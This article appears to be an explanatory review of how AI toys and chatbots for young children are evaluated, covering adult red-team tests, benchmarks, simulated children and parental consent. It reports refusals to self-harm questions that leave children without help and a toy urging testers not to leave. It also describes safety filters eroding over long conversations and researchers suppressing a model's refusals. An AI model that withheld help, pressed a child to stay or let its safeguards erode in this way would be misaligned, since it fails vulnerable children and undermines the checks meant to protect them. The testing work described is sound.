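# Evaluating AI systems with young children as participants

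## What an evaluation with young children has to find out

Child-facing AI is any AI product that children themselves talk to or play with, such as a reading tutor, a story companion or a talking toy. Evaluating one means finding out whether it suits the children who will use it. Researchers routinely evaluate products with adults by giving them a consent form, letting them try the product and asking what they thought. A four-year-old cannot read the form, may wander off halfway through and will often give whatever answer the adult seems to want. Child development researchers have spent decades working around these limits, and evaluators of child-facing AI need to borrow their methods.

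The young children here are roughly two to eight years old. Those between three and five matter most because companies advertise some of these products as social companions for children as young as three, according to *A super-duper awesome pet*, a Cambridge study of play with one such toy.

### The products and their market

Talking toys are older than today's language models. Mattel's Hello Barbie used speech recognition to choose among more than 8,000 recorded lines (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026, *If My Toy Could Talk*). A tester could have listened to all of them before the doll went on sale. A generative AI toy instead composes its replies with a language model, a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so its maker can't check every possible reply in advance. Examples include the plush toys Grem, Grok and Gabbo from the Californian company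 Curio Interactive, FoloToy's conversational plush toys, Haivivi's BubblePal, and the Miko 3 robot.

The term child-facing AI leaves out much of the AI around children. Brookings' *Generation AI starts early* (2026), a guide for parents and carers, also covers AI that children never converse with, such as monitors that analyse a baby's sleep and algorithms that queue up videos. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are a borderline case because companies built them for the whole household, yet about six in ten parents of two- to eight-year-olds told pollsters that their child talks to one.

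Sales figures for AI toys are uncertain. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) gives an estimate of 22 million sold worldwide in 2025, including 10 million educational toys. The estimate comes from SNS Insider, a market-research firm whose category of "AI-integrated" toys may include toys without a language model. ISIS Malaysia, a think tank, cites a forecast that the market will grow 3.7 times between 2026 and 2035, with children aged three to eight as the largest group of users. Nearly half the parents polled for Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) had bought such a toy or considered buying one, which is firmer evidence of the toys' reach.

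### How a generative AI toy works

A single exchange has five steps. A microphone picks up sound, a speech recogniser turns it into text, a language model composes a reply, a filter checks the reply for unsuitable content, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. Makers differ in whose model they use. Gabbo contains a chatbot from OpenAI, according to Nation News' *Researchers want tighter rules for AI toys for children* (2026), while Miko states in NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* that its robot runs on the company's own conversational model. A young child can disrupt every step, whichever model is used.

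An evaluation first has to find out whether a toy can pick out the child's speech. Some toys listen constantly for a wake word, a set phrase that starts a conversation. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the three toys its adult testers tried had trouble with background noise, started up at sounds that were not speech and missed remarks meant for them. Young children seldom play alone or in quiet rooms. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how the toy Gabbo sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's when the university's researchers recorded children playing with it.

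Speech recognition is harder when a child's pronunciation is still developing. Errors also affect the reply, because the language model receives the wrong words and normally has nothing else to go by. When a three-year-old told Gabbo "I'm sad", the recogniser transcribed this wrongly, and the reply began "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot." Even a perfect transcript would have left out the child's face and tone of voice, which an adult would have noticed first.

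The language model then has to interpret its input. It learned mostly from text that adults wrote for adults, so its replies can be too hard for a small child to understand. It can also state falsehoods fluently, and it handles play badly. When a Common Sense Media tester narrated make-believe to the Miko 3 robot ("Sits down next to you"), it replied about a pop song with a similar title.

Filters can be too lax or too strict. Bondu, another plush toy, explained the drug slang "420" to a tester whose account gave the user's age as six. Gabbo answered a five-year-old's "I love you" with "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." The wording suggests that a safety rule triggered the reply, though only the maker could confirm this.

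The steps before the synthetic voice starts cause a noticeable pause. An adult waits, but a child may repeat the question, talk over the answer or leave. In the sessions with Gabbo, interrupting the toy sometimes had no effect. An evaluator who hears only a strange reply cannot tell which step produced it, which is a good reason to keep the audio as well as the transcript.

### Four questions

People who ask whether an AI toy is "good for children" may mean any of four things:

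- Is the output suitable for a child of this age?
- Does the child understand what the thing is?
- How does the child behave and feel while using it?
- Does using it change the child's development over months?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships*, describe two children, aged five and six, with an AI stuffed toy whose battery ran down. The toy said to find a charger, and the five-year-old set off to search the house alone. Few reviewers reading a transcript would mark "find a charger" as unsuitable. The problem appears only when someone watches what a child does next, and the same instruction might have been fine for an eight-year-old.

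Suitability is the only question evaluators can partly answer without a child present, by collecting the product's replies and judging them. Children's understanding is harder to assess. In the Digital Wellness Lab's *AI in Early Childhood*, one industry professional argues that finding it easy to talk doesn't mean a five-year-old can navigate a voice interface, because the hard part is grasping that the character is fictional and generated. Children often credit voice assistants with feelings and intentions, and *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) links systems that display humour, encouragement or empathy to a stronger form of this tendency. Understanding can also be partial, as when a child knows that a toy runs on a battery but still believes it gets lonely.

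To learn how children behave and feel during use, researchers have to observe them and have some way to tell frustration from boredom, and delight from mere novelty. Development is the most expensive to study. Vocabulary, friendships and the ability to calm oneself change over months, so a study has to last that long. It also needs a group of similar children without the product, because three-year-olds talk much better after half a year whether or not they own an AI toy.

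### Validity and reliability

Validity is the extent to which a measure captures what the researcher means to measure. Some AI toys send parents a summary of their child's interests, inferred from the child's conversations with the toy. Common Sense Media gives the example of a child who asks a toy many questions about dinosaurs. The child may love dinosaurs, may have noticed that the toy answers questions about them well, or may just be testing what it can answer. An accurate count of the questions can therefore be a poor measure of the child's interest.

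"Engagement", a common term in this field, has the same weakness. Zhang, Halili and Zainuddin (2026), in *Applications of generative AI in early childhood education*, report an experiment in which Chin and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT with parents during shared reading, using eight parent–child pairs with children aged five and six. ChatGPT gave more positive feedback, but parents produced more conversational turns. Which one ranks higher on engagement therefore depends on which behaviour researchers count, and they have to justify that choice before using the count as a measure of engagement.

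Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. A four-year-old who has said that a toy has feelings may say "no" when asked again, because young children tend to hear a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. A generative AI toy can also reply differently to the same sentence on another day. If a second session goes differently from the first, the cause may be the child or the toy, and an evaluator needs at least a record of both sides of the conversation to tell which.

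A measure can also be reliable but worthless. If a child says yes to every question, the answers will be consistent but will measure only the child's willingness to agree.

### What is different about ages two to eight

Limited language is the most obvious constraint. Two-year-olds speak in short phrases, and many five-year-olds who talk freely still cannot explain why they liked something. Young children communicate much of what they mean through gesture, gaze and movement, which a transcript alone misses. Their short attention spans also limit the length of sessions, so a session mostly captures a child's first reaction to a new object. That reaction may not predict how the child will respond to the object in the third week.

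Young children defer to adults. They tend to assume that an adult who asks a question already knows the answer, and they may keep playing a game they dislike because a friendly stranger set it up. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they are enjoying themselves.

Young children's abilities differ greatly with age. A study that pools four- to eight-year-olds combines children who cannot yet read with children who read chapter books, so its average result may not describe any of them. Official guidance is often even less specific. The Digital Wellness Lab found that most recommendations treat children broadly, often grouping together everyone from birth to 17.

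The subtlest difficulty is telling what a child believes from what the child is pretending. The two children in Shah and Murphy-Reuter's account named their AI toy "Gremmy", tied a bow round its ear and tucked it into a doll's bed beside the stuffed animals. Children have treated toys that could not talk the same way. A hug or an "I love you" may show that a child believes the toy has feelings, or only that the child is playing, and the behaviour looks the same either way. Some writers think generative AI makes the ambiguity worse. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* argues that open-ended, personalised replies blur the line between using a tool and having company. That is plausible, but it needs testing with children, who can pretend and be mistaken about the toy at almost the same time.

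### How much evidence exists

Direct evidence on young children and generative AI toys is scarce. For *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys*, the Cambridge team searched four databases covering psychology, education and engineering. They kept seven of the 346 results, all studies of generative AI toys designed for children aged five and under. These studies covered AI literacy and education, toy design, and user experience. The team found little or nothing on the toys' effects on education, development, mental health or privacy.

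The seven studies are also old. Spichak reports that they appeared between 2019 and 2022, before language models spread through consumer products, and only one of the toys, a penguin-shaped reading robot called Luka, is commercially available. The review therefore found almost nothing about the toys parents can buy now. According to Nation News, none of the seven studies focused on the toddlers themselves.

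A later, broader review by Zhang and colleagues covered 29 studies of generative AI in early childhood education, published between December 2022 and July 2025, all but one of them in 2024 or later. According to their list of samples, nine studies included only adults, mostly teachers. The other 20 involved roughly 600 children aged three to eight, but only three were limited to children aged five or under, and those three had 44 children or families in total. Most of the research concerned language and storytelling. The reviewers found gains in learning, but these consistently depended on an adult taking an active part, and the studies of children's learning were short. One of them, with nine South Korean families, ran for four weeks. These findings don't establish whether a toy that a child uses alone helps or harms over a year.

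Two more reviews from 2026 widen the coverage but don't focus on toys. *Artificial Intelligence in Early Years Education* covers 64 studies of AI for children up to age six. Most of them examine language and cognitive development and use narrower tools, such as speech-analysis systems and robots. Social and emotional outcomes received much less attention. *The role of generative AI in facilitating children's creative thinking* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 22 empirical studies on that subject, from searches updated in May 2026. In October 2026, Xiao and colleagues, who studied children aged seven to nine, still described research on children's actual interactions with generative AI toys as limited.

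Policy writing has a similar gap. The Digital Wellness Lab analysed more than 30 policy and advocacy documents on children and AI and found that about 66% of the coverage went to privacy, bias and safety, 19% to child development, 10% to children's understanding of AI and 5% to relationships and attachment. The documents were policy briefs, white papers and reports, so the 5% is better read as a measure of what organisations give advice about than as a share of published research, which is how Shah and Murphy-Reuter present it.

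## What can be tested without children

Evaluators can judge a product's replies in three ways before any child has used it. Adults can pose as children and talk to the product, researchers can ask it a fixed list of child-like questions, or a language model can simulate a child talking to it.

| Method | What goes in | Who or what scores the replies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults posing as children | Spoken questions to a toy from a shop | The testers | Usually a description, sometimes the percentage of unsuitable replies |
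| Fixed question sets | The same typed questions for every model | Usually another language model | An average score, or the percentage of replies with a particular fault |
| Simulated children | Messages that a language model writes in response to each reply | Usually another language model | An average score and its change over the conversation |

Adult testers use a complete toy. The other two methods usually test a language model through typed text, without the microphone, the speech recogniser or any filters the toy's maker adds.

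### Adults posing as children

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested AI toys for its annual safety report in 2025 and 2026. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), its researchers bought four toys and asked them about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. They also examined privacy, parental controls and features that encourage a child to keep playing. One toy could not stay connected to the internet, which left Curio's Grok rocket, the Miko 3 robot and Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy. The researchers set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

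The researchers raised mature topics early in some conversations and at greater length in others, which lasted from ten minutes to an hour. In the short exchanges, all three toys usually avoided the question or referred the user to an adult, though Kumma often gave some information first. In the long ones, Kumma described sexual practices in detail and introduced several that the researchers had not mentioned, while Grok stayed within its limits. Miko 3 remembered almost nothing from one prompt to the next, so a long conversation with it was in effect a series of short ones, and its better result may be due as much to poor memory as to good filtering.

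Filters can weaken over a long conversation because a language model bases each reply on everything said so far. A question reached in small steps can seem like a natural continuation, even if the model would refuse it at the start of a conversation. A tester who asks only one question will miss this failure. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o was Kumma's default model, acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions.

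The 2026 test covered seven toys. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), two of them, GoLabs' AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, talked explicitly about sex and listed places in a home to look for knives. Both toys' filters weakened as the conversations went on. Sellers advertise the bunny for children as young as three. It had also given explicit answers in 2025, and Alilo said in December of that year that it was carrying out a detailed review. FoloToy suspended sales for a time after the 2025 findings, and its bear, Kumma, had improved a year later, cutting off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats.

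A test result applies only to the version of a toy's software that was tested. In 2025, owners of the Kumma bear could switch it to a different language model through a web page, and a parent could not have told from the bear's appearance which model was running.

Some of the 2026 findings did not depend on anyone pretending to be a child. Grok and the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Ropet also took photographs of a researcher in a mode that its maker says prevents new photographs. Adult testing is most convincing for findings like these, because a camera works the same way for adults and children. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's soon pulled the products the report flagged, according to Belsky (2026) in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*.

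Conversations are harder to interpret. Murray and colleagues concede that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way their researchers did, so their transcripts show what a toy can say but not how often a child would hear it. They present the replies as a sample, without a score, because the toys gave different answers to the same question on different occasions.

In tests of Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, Common Sense Media judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children. That percentage depends heavily on the questions asked. Testers who try to elicit unsuitable outputs will get more of them than a child who wants to talk about dinosaurs, so 27% is not an estimate of how often they occur at home. Finding rare failures also takes far more conversations than a few testers can hold.

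Adult voices probably make the test too easy for the speech recogniser. Even so, when several PIRG researchers said Miko 3's name, the toy sometimes misheard it as the title of a shooting game. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* describes a BBC investigation in which an AI teddy was asked how babies are made and, apparently mishearing, refused to help with a killing. Testers can't find such faults by typing questions, and they may also miss them if an adult speaks clearly to the toy in a quiet office. They could get closer to ordinary use by playing it existing recordings of children's speech.

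### Fixed sets of child-like questions

Improvised conversations make it hard to compare two products, because each conversation is different. A benchmark puts the same questions to every model and scores the answers by the same rule. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, present KIDBench, a benchmark for children aged seven to eleven. One of them read public posts, on sites such as X and Reddit, in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described children's questions and problems. The team then wrote 50 new questions in each of ten categories, using language a child of that age might use. The categories include sexual content, self-harm, physical health, bullying, online privacy, family relationships and harmless curiosity.

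A child psychologist and a second reviewer with training in psychology found the scenarios representative of what children raise, but no child wrote any of the questions. They began as things adults thought worth posting, which probably favours alarming and funny questions over the dull ones children mostly ask.

The researchers put the 500 questions to 13 models released between 2024 and 2026: three each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, plus DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most are small or inexpensive, and well below the strongest available. They asked each question under three conditions. In the first, nothing suggested that the user was a child. In the second, the wording hinted at it, for example by mentioning a school friend. In the third, they told the model it was answering a child aged seven to eleven.

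Without a hint, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 5. Hints raised scores by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised them by 1.67 points over the no-hint condition. When the age was stated, every model scored above 3.8, and the best, Qwen-3.6-27B, scored 4.98.

In the first condition, the scoring found a mismatch with the child's stage of development in 88.0% of replies, but a model with no reason to suspect a child is right to answer most people as adults. The third condition is closer to the case of a toy, whose maker knows that children will use it and can say so in the model's instructions. Adding one sentence of instructions is an easy remedy, but that sentence may be too vague. Curio sells the toy Grok for ages three to twelve, and a three-year-old won't understand an explanation pitched at an eleven-year-old.

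Hints improved some results, but the share of replies with factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6%, perhaps because the models simplified too much. KIDBench also found a problem that a search for forbidden content would miss. Of 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm, about a quarter advised the child to turn to a parent or family member without any caveat. Fewer than a third explicitly recommended an adult who was not involved in the harm.

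Other benchmarks define success differently. Jiao and colleagues (2026) built Safe-Child-LLM from adversarial prompts, which are written to get past a model's safeguards. According to Arif and colleagues, the scoring records whether the safeguards failed and how ethically the model refused. But a refusal can also fail a child. In KIDBench, 83.8% of replies about self-harm refused without giving adequate guidance. A benchmark that checks only whether the model withheld harmful content could pass a reply that leaves an unhappy nine-year-old without help.

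CAREBench, from Krishna-Kumar and colleagues (2026), covers risks that can develop before any explicit harm, including grooming, manipulation, impersonation and emotional dependency. For risks this serious, a failure rate (the percentage of replies that fall below a set standard) is more useful than an average. A model that scored 5 on 99 replies and 1 on the hundredth would average 4.96, even though one reply had gone badly wrong.

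### Scoring by a language model

KIDBench's no-hint condition alone produced 6,500 replies, more than a small team of psychologists could easily read, so Arif and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to score the replies. For each reply, the model received the question, a scoring guide and extra rules for the question's category. It gave separate scores for safe content, age-appropriate language, emotional support, moral guidance and boundary-setting, and labelled any faults. When the researchers specified a country, it also scored cultural fit.

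They chose this judge after comparing seven language models on 100 question-and-reply pairs. DeepSeek's scores agreed moderately to strongly with those of the other models and were the strictest. This agreement is evidence that the scores are reliable, but it doesn't show that they are valid, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes about what helps a child. The researchers have not checked the scores directly against those of human experts. The judge also comes from the same company as one of the 13 models under test, and a language model may give higher scores to replies that resemble its own.

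Some indirect support comes from KIDLlama, a model the team trained with the judge's feedback. Three people compared its replies with those of Qwen-3.6-27B on 90 questions, and each preferred KIDLlama's on 53 to 56 of them. The judge's ratings therefore overlap with the preferences of at least some people. Qwen-3.6-27B had scored 4.98, so the comparison also shows that a near-perfect score can mean little. The three people agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.452, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so human opinion is not a fixed standard either.

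*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) introduces ChildSafe, a benchmark built around simulated children. It adds a cruder step before the judge. A program searches each reply for prohibited words, which differ by age, and gives the reply zero if it finds one. "Meet up" counts as high-risk for six- to eight-year-olds, so a reply warning a child of that age never to meet up with a stranger would also score zero. Replies that pass go to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which rates them from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions.

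### Simulated children

Tests made of fixed questions allow only one answer to each, so they miss what happens when a child asks "why?" again. A simulated child is a language model instructed to talk like a child of a given age, so it can follow up on whatever the product has just said. For KIDBench's longer test, Arif and colleagues had Google's Gemma-4-31B play the child in 100 scenarios, each with a goal for the child to pursue. Every conversation ran for five questions and five replies. Because of its safety training, the model sometimes refused to voice a child in a sensitive situation. The researchers suppressed these refusals by altering the model's internal activity, and then found none in 500 of its messages.

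KIDBench measures decline in two ways. The first is the slope of a straight line fitted to the five scores. The second, the peak drop, is the first score minus the lowest of the four later ones. If the scores are 4.4, 4.6, 4.0, 4.6 and 4.4, the slope is zero but the peak drop is 0.4. Because the peak drop picks out the worst of four later replies, ordinary variation can produce one without any decline. The largest peak drop in KIDBench, 0.959 points, may therefore partly reflect such variation.

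The slopes show a real decline, mostly in smaller or older models such as Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. Scores for newer and larger models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, stayed nearly level. Stating the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly change how fast they fell.

The models in KIDBench declined mainly because they became less supportive and fell back on generic refusals, with no general increase in harmful content, whereas Kumma grew more explicit in PIRG's tests. The products differed, and PIRG's researchers persisted for up to an hour, far beyond KIDBench's five questions. A model that holds steady in KIDBench could still fail during a long play session.

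Murali and colleagues simulate four age groups: six to eight, nine to eleven, 12 to 14 and 15 to 17. They start with instructions based on developmental psychology and then adjust three settings:

- **Randomness.** The wording varies more for the youngest group, as a stand-in for young children's less predictable behaviour.
- **Length.** Each message has a cap, from 150 tokens (words or parts of words) for the youngest to 400 for the oldest.
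- **Vocabulary.** A filter favours words that are common at that age in CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children.

The second setting caps what the simulated child writes at 150 tokens, which the team intended to imitate a child who loses track of a long conversation. But the cap doesn't make the simulated child forget what it has read, and 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, is a long speech for a six-year-old.

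The simulated children talked to four models, all released in 2025 and since superseded. On the combined scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.777, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.762, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.720 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored about 0.70. The models averaged 0.715 with the youngest group and 0.797 with nine- to eleven-year-olds. Murali and colleagues call this an 11.5% drop, which is the gap divided by the lower score. A drop is normally measured from the higher score, which gives 10.3%.

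The models may well serve younger users worse, but the scoring could account for part of the gap. Both the list of prohibited words and the weight of each dimension change with the child's age, so an identical reply can score lower when the simulated child is seven than when it is ten. The paper also reports 300 conversations in one place and 1,200 in another. If 300 is correct, each model had only about 19 conversations with each age group.

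### Whether a simulated child talks like a real one

Of these two simulations, only ChildSafe's was compared with recorded child speech. In the youngest group, simulated messages averaged 4.2 units, against 4.1 in the CHILDES recordings. Vocabulary variety was 0.45 against 0.48, and sentence complexity was 1.2 against 1.3. None of the three differences was statistically significant. Expert reviewers could also reliably tell the four simulated age groups apart.

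This support is weaker than it appears, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two things are alike, especially in a small sample. The team had also used CHILDES to set the vocabulary, so some resemblance was built in. The reviewers' success shows that the simulated seven-year-old differs from the simulated sixteen-year-old, but the two could differ even if neither resembles a real child.

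More importantly, all three measures describe the form of sentences, not what children choose to ask, when they change the subject or how they react to a reply they can't follow. Measuring these behaviors would take a large collection of real conversations between children and AI, which Murali and colleagues say doesn't exist. They claim only that their simulated children are plausible enough for a stress test.

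KIDBench had three adults rate 100 of its simulated child's questions. They found 70% clearly child-like, 26% child-like with minor problems and 4% not child-like. These ratings measure how well the questions match adults' idea of a child, and the language model's simulation may be based on the same idea.

Neither simulation includes preschoolers, the children who matter most for AI toys. KIDBench starts at age seven and ChildSafe at six, while companies sell toys for three-year-olds. Simulating younger children would take more than changing the age in the instructions, because typed text can't capture a three-year-old's nod or held-up spoon. CHILDES does contain many recordings of children under six, so researchers could at least compare a simulated preschooler's words with those of real children.

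### What simulation spares children and what it leaves out

Testing without children is most justified where the test itself could do harm. PIRG's long conversations with toys exposed a danger that a polite ten-minute session would probably have missed, but no responsible researcher would spend an hour steering a toy towards sexual content while a four-year-old listened. Murali and colleagues make the same argument for simulation, which lets researchers look for failures without putting real children in adversarial tests. Simulations can also be repeated, so a maker could run thousands of conversations after every software update and before any child takes part in a study.

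They add that a model which fails with a plausible simulated child is a cause for concern, even if the simulation is imperfect. That argument is sound provided a real child might say something similar. A pass is not grounds for reassurance, though, because the simulated child is a patient, literate user who types complete messages and stays for all five turns. Real children mumble, fall silent and wander off. Some also do what a toy tells them, like the five-year-old who went looking for a charger because a toy had asked for one, and a simulated child can't physically act on such a request.

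Some scores need more evidence than a transcript can provide. One of ChildSafe's nine dimensions is long-term impact, on which the four models scored between 0.41 and 0.57. GPT-4o produced those scores from five-turn conversations in which no child took part. The scores are a language model's predictions about development, and nobody has tested them by following children over time.

Tests without children also cannot show whether an AI system would cause a child confusion, distress or attachment. When PIRG's researchers told Miko 3 that they were leaving, it sometimes urged them to stay or offered to come along. An adult tester can record that reply and object to it, but cannot tell from it whether a four-year-old would feel guilty, stay longer, or laugh and run off. A simulated child's response would only be a guess at the reaction that researchers need to observe.

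## Parental permission, the child's assent and signs of refusal

A four-year-old cannot legally agree alone to take part in an evaluation of an AI product. Under research ethics, a parent or guardian gives permission, and the child, if able, gives assent.

### The American rule

The best-known version of this rule is Subpart D of 45 CFR 46, which the US Department of Health and Human Services issued in 1983 as part of its regulations on research with people. It defines permission as a parent's or guardian's agreement, and assent as the child's "affirmative agreement to participate in research". Failing to object does not by itself count as assent, so a four-year-old who lets a researcher lead her to a table has not yet assented.

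An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that examines studies before they begin, applies the rule. It sorts each study by risk:

| Risk to the child | Main extra conditions | Whose permission |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | None | One parent can be enough |
| More than minimal, with a possible direct benefit | The benefit justifies the risk and compares well with the alternatives | One parent can be enough |
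| Slightly more than minimal, with no direct benefit | The study is likely to yield vital knowledge about a disorder or condition the child has | Both parents, with exceptions such as a parent who has died |
| Anything else | The study addresses a serious problem for children's health or welfare, and the head of HHS approves it after expert and public comment | Both parents, with the same exceptions |

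The regulations define "minimal risk" as no more harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Fifteen minutes with a toy whose replies adults have already checked would normally qualify. Deliberately exposing healthy children to a toy's sexual replies would exceed minimal risk, and the third category would not permit it either, because those children have no disorder or condition for the study to explain. Adversarial tests should therefore use adults and simulated children, for legal as well as moral reasons.

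IRBs have more discretion over assent. They consider the children's ages, maturity and psychological state, and can decide for a whole group or for each child. They can waive assent if the children's abilities are too limited for them to be consulted, or under the same conditions that allow a waiver of adult consent. They can also waive it if the study offers an important benefit to health or well-being that is available nowhere else, though a test of a story companion is unlikely to offer one.

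A waiver of assent means only that the researcher doesn't need the child's agreement. Subpart D never mentions dissent, so it gives no guidance on what to do when a three-year-old whom the IRB considers too young to assent pushes the toy away. *Children and bioethics* argues that objecting takes less understanding than agreeing, and that researchers may override a young child's objection only in exceptional circumstances, such as when a study offers the only access to something important for the child's health. By that standard, researchers may not override a child's objection to a toy.

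### When a company tests its own product

Subpart D applies only to research that HHS conducts or supports, according to the June 2026 text of *To what does this subpart apply?* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The subpart therefore doesn't require a company that tests its own toy with its own money and staff to consult an IRB or ask for the child's assent.

The federal rules on research with human participants could apply to the same test if an HHS grant funded it, and a university partner would probably insist on IRB review under its own policy. Maryland law applies the federal rules to such research regardless of who funds it. Even with a grant, a test meant only to improve one product may not count as research, which the regulations define as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge.

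Federally funded researchers who interview adults can often claim an exemption from the regulations. With children, that exemption covers only educational tests and watching public behaviour without joining in. A federally funded researcher who gives a child a toy and asks what the child thinks of it will therefore normally need IRB review, though a company can do the same thing without that review.

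The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers commercial online services aimed at children under 13, including internet-connected toys, whether or not anyone calls the session research. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, counts an audio file of a child's voice as personal information, so a company must first tell a parent what it will collect and get verifiable consent. A narrow exception covers audio that a service uses only to answer the child's request and then deletes at once, but a company that keeps recordings to study them can't rely on it.

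COPPA does not require the child's assent. It governs what an online service collects, so it generally does not apply to a researcher's separate video camera that saves to a memory card, although state recording laws may. A parent who has accepted the toy's terms has not agreed to the camera, so a good permission form has a separate question for each.

### The United Kingdom and the UN Convention

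The UK has no direct equivalent of Subpart D for studies of toys. In *Beyond yes or no*, Mills, Watkins and colleagues (2026) describe a mixture of data protection law, government guidance and university ethics committees. The Department for Education recommends parental consent for children up to 16, as well as consent from the children themselves. Sheffield Hallam University's *guidance on gaining childrens consent* treats the child's assent as provisional and not always verbal, so researchers have to keep seeking it after the parents agree.

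British data protection law is broader than COPPA. It applies to universities as well as companies, and to recordings from a researcher's camera as well as the toy's microphone. But no university committee oversees a company that tests its own toy in the UK, so the gap in ethical review exists there too.

Subpart D first requires a judgement about whether a child is capable of assenting. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the UK has ratified and the United States has not, instead starts with children's right to express their views on matters that affect them. Age and maturity then influence how much weight those views carry. O'Farrelly and Tatlow-Golden (2022), in *It's up to you if you want to take part*, warn that adults can read this as permission to discount the youngest. In both countries, adults still make the legal decision about research.

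### What children understand about taking part

Assent is worth little if children don't know what they are agreeing to or think they can't stop. In *Children's Capacity to Consent to Participation in Psychological Research*, Abramovitch, Freedman and colleagues (1991) examined both problems in a series of studies with children aged five to twelve. Most understood what the researchers would ask them to do, but few fully believed that their performance would stay confidential. Most also knew they could stop, although the younger ones were unsure how, and many children of all ages expected something bad to happen if they asked to.

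*Child's assent in research* (Waligora, Dranseika and Piasecki, 2014) reports that of the 21 five- and six-year-olds in one study, about 62% answered the researchers' questions adequately, but only two (10%) understood the study's purpose. Other teams' results vary widely. Burke and colleagues (2005) found that 73% of six- to nine-year-olds understood the purpose of a medical study after an explanation designed for their age, although only 24% could define "research". Ondrusek and colleagues (1998), with just 18 participants aged five to eighteen, found that those under nine understood little or nothing about most aspects of the study. Waligora and colleagues suggest that poor explanations may account for some of the failures.

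The researcher's words about stopping seem to matter a great deal. *Children's capacity to agree to psychological research* (Abramovitch, Freedman and colleagues, 1995) reports a second series of studies, in which children aged seven to twelve were much more likely to stop if the experimenter said explicitly that she would not be upset. In several of the studies, the same reassurance from parents made no difference. Evidence is mixed on whether a parent's permission puts pressure on the child. In the 1991 studies, permission seemed to make children more likely to agree and carry on, but in several of the 1995 studies, knowing about it had no effect.

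None of these experiments included three- or four-year-olds. Younger children may be even less sure how to stop, so an evaluator has good reason to show them how as well as tell them.

### Whether assent at three is a formality

A child who cannot explain why a study exists cannot weigh up whether to join it. *Consent and assent in paediatric research in low-income settings* raises the question of how someone judged unable to consent can give "affirmative agreement". Many researchers avoid the difficulty by setting a minimum age for assent. Subpart D does not specify one, but the US National Commission that studied research with children in the 1970s chose seven, and Howery, Lashley and colleagues (2025), in *Honoring childhood agency in developmental research*, still describe assent as not formally required below that age. In the 79 studies that Cayouette, O'Hearn and colleagues (2022) reviewed,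 the stated minimum ages ranged from five to 13, and 66 of the studies did not specify what information the children received.

The opposing view is that very young children can show clearly what they want. According to Mills and colleagues, a 2025 review by Kelly and colleagues found that children as young as two can communicate preferences without words, and that written assent forms are unsuitable up to the age of eight. A child who cannot understand a form may therefore still be able to choose whether to take part.

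O'Farrelly and Tatlow-Golden tried a simpler tool, a booklet with pictures of each activity, in four studies with 270 children aged two to five. One four-year-old said yes to every page until the last, which was about the choice being his. He then asked the researcher to come back another day because he wanted to play. Two children aged four or five declined altogether, although their parents had agreed. Two four-year-olds did everything except have their height and weight measured.

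Those refusals suggest that some children used the choice, but nobody ran the same studies without booklets, so the children might have refused anyway. The researchers conclude that the method works from age two, but every refusal they describe came from a child of four or older. Their conclusion about two-year-olds depends more on the general finding that children of that age can signal what they like and dislike.

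People who disagree about whether a three-year-old can assent are partly talking about different decisions. She can agree to play with a toy now, with the adult in front of her, but she can't agree to a company storing her voice, so her parent has to decide that. Her agreement is therefore weak evidence that she understands the study, while her refusal is good evidence that she wants to stop. Asking for her assent is a formality if the researcher would continue regardless of what she did.

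Waligora and colleagues propose making assent a standard requirement from school age, at five to seven. They defend a fixed threshold on the grounds that researchers tend to skip vague requirements. They cite the Polish part of a large asthma study, whose plan did not include asking children for assent. Of 706 participants aged six to fourteen questioned later, 42% said that nobody had asked their opinion about taking part. For toys sold to three-year-olds, the proposed threshold would leave out many of the intended users. An evaluator could still have a clear rule by seeking assent from every child who can follow a simple explanation and stopping for any child who objects.

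### Assent that a child can take back

Mills and colleagues worked with more than 600 children, aged from three to the mid-teens, on games about the law in everyday life. At first they asked children of all ages to sign a form, but excited children signed without question. The team dropped signatures for those under 13 and relied on assent instead.

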